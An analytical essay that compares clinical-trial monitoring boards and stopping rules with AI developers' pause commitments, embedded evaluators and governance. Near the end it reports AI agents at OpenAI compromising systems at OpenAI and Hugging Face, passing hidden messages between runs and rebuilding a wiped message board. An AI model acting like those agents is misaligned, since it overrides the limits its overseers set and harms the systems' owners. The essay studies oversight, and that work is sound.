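The closest equivalent to a binding boundary in AI development is the if-then commitment. If a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and if it can't provide them, it must pause. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. With such a commitment, people who disagree about whether or when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they do. A skeptic should find the promise easy to make, because they don't expect to have to keep it.

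Anthropic expected its own commitments to push its staff to finish safeguards on time and to encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It also expected that a model crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments to act.

The wording of AI developers' policies, like that of trial protocols, ranges from mandatory to advisory. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's policy says the company "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that, outside a few defined cases, the company "would strongly consider pausing".

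### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's first policy was much closer to a binding rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

| Version | Position on pausing |
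|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safety procedures can't keep up |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, but an overall argument replaces tests named in advance |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its competitors at the frontier have strong safeguards and it doesn't |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |

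Version 2.0 had already left more to judgment. Reaching the threshold for autonomous replication would previously have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but version 2.0 made it a checkpoint that triggered more evaluation instead. The pause commitment remained until version 3.0.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons for dropping the commitment to pause. It argues that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

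The thresholds had also proved harder to interpret than Anthropic expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory study, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

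Critics focused on the broken promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defended the change, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had made a commitment it could not undo. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was such a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything, and asked why others should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

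Anthropic reserved the right to revise, and a promise that makes the world less safe is a bad one to keep. But it could have made the same arguments about competition in 2023, and a commitment is meant to hold even when it becomes hard to keep. A trial sponsor couldn't defend continuing past a harm boundary by saying that a rival was testing the same drug. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because stopping a trial protects its participants whatever the rival does, while stopping one AI developer may leave the public exposed to the others.

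A more specific weakness is how version 3.0 handles uncertainty. Anthropic commits to delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it, or "strong evidence" that every competitor at the frontier has contained the risk. If it can't tell, neither commitment applies, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic revised the definition of that term in April and again in July 2026.

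### What OpenAI allows if rivals proceed

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the case for lowering safeguards. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer releases or develops a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. So if OpenAI doesn't know what its rivals are doing, its original requirements stay in force.

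The clause in OpenAI's framework resembles a well-written override clause because it names the circumstances in advance and requires disclosure. Its weakness is that OpenAI makes every judgment itself. OpenAI may also drop the clause in rewriting the framework.

### An automatic pause with a discretionary restart

A rule can require a pause and leave the rest to judgment. Some of OpenAI's monitoring already works almost this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A team that can't tell whether the danger is real is therefore expected to pause.

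The main advantage of a short pause is that it causes little loss, so a lower probability of harm can trigger it. Under the rule for unequal losses, a ratio of 99 to 1 justified stopping when the probability of harm exceeded 1%. If that stop lasts a year, a two-week pause causes about 1/26 of the loss, so it is justified when the probability exceeds roughly 0.04%, provided that a review during the pause would reveal the danger.

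Some trials require confirmation before anyone can act. In *Effect of intermediate care on mortality following emergency abdominal surgery*, a first result beyond the boundary triggers a second analysis after about 100 more patients or 25 more deaths. The board can advise stopping if the second result is also beyond the boundary. This is a sensible check on an apparent benefit that may be due to chance, but the same rule applies to harm, where waiting for confirmation could mean more deaths. AI developers can often avoid this trade-off by pausing training and repeating the evaluation on a saved checkpoint.

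An automatic pause is weakest at the restart, when all the original pressure returns. If a developer can review the evidence every two weeks until it is satisfied, each review is another chance to pass by luck, as with retesting a model. It also matters who does the review. Anthropic's six-week training delay, which did not follow a crossed boundary, ends with a review in January, and the company will extend it "if we are not satisfied with our progress", according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. An automatic pause followed by that kind of restart would guarantee little more than time to think.

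### A published explanation for every override

A developer could also keep the power to override a boundary but have to explain each override. Trials have a private version of this. The protocol in *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, for an intensive care trial, gives the steering committee the final say. If it rejects the monitoring board's advice to stop, the ethics committee must be told and the steering committee must meet with the board.

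Such disputes stay private in trials because publishing them would reveal which arm was ahead and could ruin the experiment. AI developers have no control arm to protect, so they could be more open than medical researchers. They may need to withhold security details or instructions for causing harm, but they can usually disclose that a result crossed a boundary, that they continued, and why.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. If someone overrode a warning, the record would name them. Later reviews would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so a reasonable choice with a bad outcome would be defensible. The researchers warn that a name is "decoration" if the record can't have consequences, and that dissent recorded afterwards could not have changed the decision.

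Anthropic's policy already includes part of this. In its Risk Reports, the company must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the report needs approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. But under version 3.0, Anthropic could publish its analysis of a powerful internal model up to 30 days after determining that the model was already in use and posed significant additional risks. A developer should publish its explanation before an override takes effect, while critics can still change the decision. If the danger is too urgent for that, the developer can pause until it has written the explanation.

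## Appointing a monitoring board and giving it access and authority

In a clinical trial, the monitoring board judges whether a result justifies stopping the trial or overriding a stopping rule. Before the first patient enrolls, the board and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets out who sits on the board, what its members see and whom they tell. AI developers have recently begun admitting outside assessors under written terms that cover some of the same matters.

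### What a charter settles

CTTI considers it essential that a board include clinicians who know the disease and statisticians who know trials. Some boards add an ethicist or a patient advocate. The sponsor usually chooses the members and pays them a fee that doesn't depend on the results, although in government trials the funding agency often appoints the board. In medicine, a sponsor may pick and pay the board, provided that the members gain nothing from a particular result and see all the data.

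Board members with no ties to the sponsor would be hard to find, because the senior experts on a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it. CTTI thinks disclosure is enough for a minor tie, such as having served years earlier on a board for another of the sponsor's products. Members declare their ties again at every meeting, and a member whose ties undermine their independence may have to resign.

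A separate statistical team turns the data into reports for the board. CTTI recommends that the team receive data on a regular schedule, not just before meetings, and that its lead statistician attend every meeting. The statistician's independence matters nearly as much as the board members' independence, since whoever compiles the tables influences what the board notices. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the staff compiling the data saw the gap in deaths widen before the board did.

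A meeting usually begins with an open session, in which the sponsor's trial leaders can discuss enrollment and data quality. They leave before the closed session, in which the members and the statistician look at results by arm. Some boards finish with an executive session for members alone. The charter also sets how many members must be present and how they reach a decision. In a charter template published in 2005, the British DAMOCLES study group asked members to seek unanimity before they vote, and suggested that the chair speak last so that the others don't simply follow.

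CTTI would let a board call extra meetings and order extra analyses without telling the sponsor. This matters because a sponsor who received such a request would guess that something looked wrong. But the board shouldn't decide for itself which events count toward the endpoint, or redesign the trial after seeing results by arm.

The board sends its recommendation, with as little other information as possible, to senior people at the sponsor who don't run the trial day to day. The sponsor normally has the final say, but if it rejects the advice, CTTI recommends that it send its reasons and the board's written recommendation to regulators and ethics committees, which can then act on their own. Much of the board's practical power comes from the fact that a company that ignores it has to explain itself to the agency that will decide whether the drug can go on sale.

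### Why the sponsor doesn't see the interim results

A sponsor that knows how its drug is doing may want to announce a lead, or may lose interest in recruiting if the drug is behind. Doctors who hear of a trend may stop enrolling patients or move them to the treatment that seems to be working better. The trend may not last, and any of these reactions can damage the trial.

The LIGHT trial had such a leak. Orexigen, a US drug company, was testing in about 8,900 patients whether its weight-loss drug, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, raised the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. A quarter of the way through, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had had one of these events. In March 2015, while the trial was still running, Orexigen made this result public in a securities filing about a patent. By the halfway point the counts were 90 and 102, so between the two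 analyses the drug arm had 55 events and the placebo arm 43. The trial ended early, and its investigators concluded in *JAMA* in 2016 that the drug's cardiovascular safety remained uncertain.

AI developers can't easily work this way, because they run most of the tests themselves and need the results to fix their models. They could leave the final test to outsiders who hold the questions, as with retesting, and who report only a score. For most other results, the developer sees everything and the people who might object see only what it chooses to show them, which is the reverse of the problem in medicine.

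### The VIGOR trial and a board with ties to the sponsor

The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds, and it did. But the monitoring board had to deal with a possible heart risk. By November 1999, about 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen, according to a timeline that NPR published in 2007.

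The arms were about the same size, so the simple calculation used for torcetrapib gives a z of about 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.0005, which is below even the Haybittle-Peto threshold of 0.001. The board found the trend disconcerting but thought the numbers were small, and it let the trial continue. The trial had no plan for analyzing cardiovascular events, and in December the board asked Merck to prepare one.

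There was a case for continuing VIGOR because it had no placebo arm, so naproxen might have been protecting the heart rather than rofecoxib harming it. Merck later favored this explanation. But a patient choosing between the two drugs would have wanted to know about the difference in heart risk whatever its cause. The Women's Health Initiative's board had investigators warn participants about early heart trouble even though it had not crossed a stopping boundary.

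Merck's plan stopped counting cardiovascular events on February 10, 2000, a month before the cutoff for stomach events. The published paper therefore listed 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, leaving out three more on rofecoxib. In 2005, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* issued an expression of concern about the omission. The academic authors replied that they had followed a cutoff chosen in advance. By then Merck had withdrawn the drug, after a placebo-controlled trial in 2004 found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

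Harlan Krumholz and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2007 that the board's chair had disclosed family holdings of about $73,000 in Merck stock, and that Merck gave him a consulting contract shortly before the trial ended. Some of Krumholz's group had themselves consulted for people suing Merck. A Merck statistician also worked with the board and knew the results by arm. None of this shows that money changed anyone's judgment, and the board did press for a cardiovascular analysis. But its decision to continue was a close call, and the chair's finances gave outsiders a lasting reason to doubt it. A charter can prevent such conflicts by barring members from owning the sponsor's stock or negotiating for work with it until the trial has ended.

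### AstraZeneca's dispute with its vaccine board

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure came from an interim analysis of data up to February 17. The trial's monitoring board had seen later data, and that night it wrote to the company and to the US agencies backing the trial. The *Washington Post* obtained the letter and reported that the board put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74% and told AstraZeneca, "Decisions like this are what erode public trust in the scientific process."

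The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the board's concern public shortly after midnight. Two days later AstraZeneca published an updated efficacy figure of 76%, and the final paper gave 74%. The vaccine was clearly effective by any of these figures, and some scientists thought the public argument damaged confidence in it more than the original announcement had.

Boards almost never take a dispute outside the trial. This one could, mainly because the institute had convened it to watch several government-backed vaccine trials, so its members could write to someone other than AstraZeneca. A board that answered only to the company would have had to choose between staying silent and breaching confidentiality. The episode also exposed a gap in most charters, which closely regulate what the board says but place almost no limits on the sponsor's statements.

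### The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a governance body with some formal authority. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes a Safety and Security Committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, can delay a release. The announcement gives it no explicit power to stop a training run. In a clinical trial, a monitoring board that learned the results from the sponsor's executives instead of its own statistician would be in a weak position to question what it was told.

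Committee members are also directors of an organization with a large stake in OpenAI's success. The attorneys general of California and Delaware tried to limit this conflict of interest when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), directors making safety and security decisions must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. The group considers this requirement the most important of 20 concessions.

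Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exercises its power by appointing directors to the company's board, where its appointees now hold a majority. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust innovative but complain that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders' powers to override it are poorly understood. (Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.) Even a trust without these weaknesses would be a slow way to stop a training run, because replacing directors takes time and the new ones would still have to act.

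Neither body examines models itself. Both companies use embedded evaluators for that, and Anthropic's terms with METR are the most generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. The same report describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

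Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is more awkward. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group.

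METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens (free use of their models). Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. By CTTI's standard, some of those ties might call for disclosure and others for replacing a team member. Not many people can evaluate a frontier model, so a rule excluding everyone with a connection would leave few candidates.

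OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their subjects:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.
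- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

| Body | Who appoints and pays | What it sees | What it may publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Part of OpenAI's own board structure | Briefings from company leaders | Reports to the board | A release, which it can delay |
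| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose their successors | Risk Reports that rely heavily on what competitors do | Little; even its governing agreement is secret | Nothing directly; it appoints most directors |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it; METR funds itself | Most of what internal risk staff see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings without approval, after narrow redactions | No stated power |
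| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it and pays | Employee-like access promised; less than METR so far | Less than METR | No stated power |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Selected models, training data and staff, for four months | Two reports, after redactions | No stated power |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it; METR takes no payment | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Findings, after redactions | No stated power |
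| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it and approves its staff; no payment | A few models and selected evaluations, for six weeks | Findings on released models only, after redactions | No stated power |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Model internals during training | Some findings as the work proceeds | No stated power |

No outside assessor in the table can stop anything. Transluce comes closest to a monitoring board's position, because its full findings go to people who can. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted report, including results on internal models that the public won't see. Transluce can take disputes about access first to its contact at OpenAI, then to company executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly.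 If OpenAI gave the other assessors the same rights and let them report before each major decision, the committee would have something like a board's independent statistician.

### The argument over employee-level access

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

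Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold material because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

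Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back. thezvi welcomes the agreements as useful research, but notes that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

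OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. An assessor with full access could leak trade secrets or become a target for hackers, but METR works under much broader terms at Anthropic, which has similar secrets to protect. Early experience at OpenAI is also discouraging. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This is a single report from a small outlet, and Apollo's own findings should settle the matter.

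Medical practice supports the complaint about limited access more than the complaint that OpenAI chose its assessors. Trial sponsors also choose and pay their monitoring boards, so OpenAI's choice isn't disqualifying in itself. But a monitoring board sees all the accumulating data and can order a new analysis without the sponsor knowing. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge how much the refusals mattered.

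Access is also of little use without enough time and staff. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A trial board avoids this problem because a statistician has been preparing its data since the first patient enrolled. An embedded team would need a similar standing operation, with its own tools and a regular feed of results, before it could advise on a decision that has to be made within days.

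### Auditors under the White House Accord and state law

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that companies would police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds this claim plausible but thinks it is telling that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's stronger promise.

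State law has so far relied more on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report how involved outside evaluators were, but the act doesn't require it to hire any. In Illinois, House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025, proposed requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols.

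Such an audit would fill the gap that thezvi identified, but it wouldn't replace a monitoring board. An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its procedures over the past year. A board looks at results as they arrive and advises on what to do next, so it can find that a trial is dangerous even when everyone has followed the protocol.

Developers could also set up an internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it audits. The team could check the models, the surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, including whether escalation and override procedures work. Internal auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Gomez and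 colleagues see advantages in combining a permanent chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists for particular reviews. Such a team could do for a developer's board what the statistical team does for a monitoring board, as long as the chief executive could not fire its head or edit its reports.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues think embedded evaluators need more than access. They take bank supervision as their model, as Anthropic did when it announced its plan for evaluators. A bank supervisor's funding doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They argue that an evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has neither this independent funding nor any of these powers.

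Their alternative is an independent team inside each frontier developer. All the participating companies would pay into a common fund that an outside body administers, so no company would pay its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to the outside body, with a time limit at each step. The head of the team would not report to the chief executive and could stop three kinds of action:

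- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.

A contract would create these powers at first, and legislation would follow. According to the proposal, American bank supervision began in a similar way, when the New York clearing house examined its member banks and suspended or expelled the ones that failed. The contract would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed it, so that the first to sign wouldn't be bound alone. An emergency stop would be short unless the outside body extended it, and the developer would have a fast right of appeal. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions *not* to act. The need for such a record is illustrated by Switzerland's bank regulator, which had expressed concerns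 about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

This supervisor would have more authority than almost any medical monitoring board. Boards can manage without the power to stop a trial partly because sponsors need a regulator's approval. An AI developer that overrides its evaluators needs no comparable approval for most decisions, so a contractual power to stop would partly make up for the missing regulator.

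The arrangement is weakest when a stop would cost a company a great deal. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, which might work if enough of them agreed. A supervisor could also have a reason to stop work too often, because the public would blame them for a catastrophe but not for a delayed medicine. The right of appeal would have to correct for that.

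The plan for the outside body also needs work. It would have five to seven members, with no seat for any developer it judges, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of its money. But the draft terms describe it as neither a regulator nor an evaluator of models. It would read companies' public answers about who can stop what. The same body is supposed to hear unresolved concerns and decide whether to extend an emergency stop, and it could hardly do that well without technical staff and access to the evidence. (Three of the four Rosenbacke co-authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends.)

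### When OpenAI's board used its authority

Even complete legal authority can fail in practice. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors. Four of the six directors supported the decision, and nobody seriously disputed their power to make it.

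Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many of them stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, later became one of the first members of the independent Safety and Security Committee.

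A law firm that reviewed the chief executive's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. Removing a popular chief executive is a much larger step than delaying a model, and the directors explained so little that even people inclined to support them could not defend the decision. A board that halted a training run because a result had crossed a published boundary would be in a stronger position, because the company would have accepted that boundary in advance.

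Investors, partners waiting for the model, and employees who own shares could all lose from a long halt, and a board that can't train or run models itself depends on the developer's staff to carry out its decision. Clinical trial monitoring boards rarely face this problem, because hospital doctors don't usually own the drug company and can stop giving a drug the same day. A developer could test beforehand whether its staff would comply by letting the outside party with the power to stop training halt a minor run without warning, then recording how long the shutdown took and who tried to reverse it.

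## Pausing, stopping and restarting

A recommendation to stop a trial can lead to weeks of work. Somebody has to find out what happened, tell the people who need to know, look after those already treated, and decide whether the trial can resume. In medicine, laws and protocols set much of this procedure in advance, including who must agree to a restart. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in 2026 and decided much of the procedure as they went.

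### From a serious event to a decision

Some trials pause after a single participant falls ill, even though no stopping boundary has been crossed. Under US drug regulations, a doctor in a trial must immediately report a serious adverse event to the sponsor, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions and lasting disabilities. If the event is unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the sponsor has 15 days to notify FDA and the trial's other investigators. If such an event is fatal or life-threatening, the deadline for notifying FDA is 7 days.

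The doctor may need to know what the patient received, so blinded trials have a way to reveal one person's treatment without unblinding everyone else's. The monitoring board can compare the two arms, and it considers how common the illness normally is, how soon after treatment it began, and whether similar cases have occurred in other trials. If a reaction fades when the patient stops the drug and returns when they take it again, the drug is probably the cause. Doctors call this a positive rechallenge, though they rarely give a drug again on purpose after a dangerous reaction.

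The board then makes its recommendation, and the sponsor decides whether to follow it. A sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the affected trials within five working days. It must also notify FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has taken part. Investigators tell participants about findings that might affect their willingness to stay in the trial.

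Participants still need care after a trial stops. Some drugs are dangerous to quit suddenly, so doctors lower the dose gradually. Harm can also appear long after the last dose, so investigators keep monitoring participants. The Women's Health Initiative confirmed the increase in breast cancer by following its participants for years after they stopped taking hormones.

### Pauses, clinical holds and terminations

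A sponsor can pause its own trial and later restart it. The FDA can also delay or suspend a trial by ordering a clinical hold, which the sponsor can't lift.

| | Who orders it | What happens to participants | Who can restart the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The sponsor, often on the board's advice | Usually no new enrollment or doses, but follow-up continues | The sponsor, unless a regulator or ethics board has intervened |
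| Clinical hold | FDA | Nobody new receives the drug, and those taking it stop unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety | The sponsor, after FDA notifies it that it may |
| Termination | The sponsor or FDA | Treatment ends, but care and follow-up continue | Nobody; further testing requires a new trial |

FDA can impose a hold if a trial poses an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the sponsor hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. The agency therefore doesn't have to show that a drug is dangerous. It can also order a partial hold, for example on higher doses only. Unless participants are in immediate danger, FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. It can give the order by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.

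To restart a trial on hold, the sponsor must correct the problems FDA identified or otherwise satisfy the agency that the trial can proceed. Once the sponsor has responded to every issue, FDA has 30 days to reply. If the agency misses that deadline, the trial still can't resume without its permission.

The regulations contain no general list of restart criteria. FDA identifies the problems when it imposes the hold, and the sponsor answers them.

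### One illness in a vaccine trial

On September 6, 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford paused trials of their COVID-19 vaccine because a British volunteer developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. About 18,000 people had received a study vaccine by then. The team had also paused briefly in July after another volunteer developed neurological symptoms, which doctors later diagnosed as multiple sclerosis.

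Transverse myelitis is rare, with perhaps four new cases per million people a year. If the 18,000 volunteers had been in the trials for three months on average, the expected number of cases was about 0.02, so even one case looks alarming. But many other rare illnesses would have alarmed the doctors just as much. If there were 50 such illnesses, each as common as transverse myelitis, the chance of at least one case among them was about 60%. A single case justified an investigation but couldn't show that the vaccine had caused it.

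An independent safety committee and the British regulator reviewed the evidence, and the British trials restarted on September 12, after six days. Trials resumed in Brazil and South Africa within days and in Japan on October 2. The US trial resumed on October 23, after 47 days, when the FDA authorized it. Reuters reported that the agency had widened its inquiry to earlier vaccines by the same scientists. In India, the Serum Institute, which was testing the same vaccine, stopped its trial only after the national regulator asked why it had not.

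The dates differed mostly because some regulators wanted more reassurance than others. But waiting longer disrupted dosing in the US trial, which had begun at the end of August with two doses planned four weeks apart. Everyone who had received a first dose before the pause missed the scheduled date for the second.

Regulators approved the restart without requiring proof that the vaccine was harmless. They judged only that the known risks were acceptable for further testing. When Merryn Voysey and colleagues published results from the trials in *The Lancet* that December, they still listed the illness as possibly related to the vaccine. In 2021 regulators linked the vaccine to a different problem, a clotting disorder in roughly one of every 100,000 people vaccinated, which trials of this size would probably have missed.

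### Two months before OpenAI understood the warning

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. No person directed the individual steps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

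Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Medicine's reporting rules are designed to shorten such gaps. A doctor has to report a serious event even if it looks like a coincidence, because the sponsor may have similar reports from other hospitals. An AI developer could require staff to tell a central safety team about any unauthorized connection from a test environment before they know the cause. Many of these connections would turn out to be harmless, just as many hospital admissions in a drug trial turn out to be unrelated to the drug.

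OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's first repair failed because it didn't address whatever had led the agents to build their message board. The company rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the board, but the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. This was a kind of positive rechallenge, since the behavior returned when the same conditions did.

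### The pauses and delays of 2026

The table includes holds on training, internal use and release.

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | Decision-maker | Scope | Restart condition | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | Unexpected failures of a long-running model | OpenAI | Internal access to the model | New tests and safeguards | None reported |
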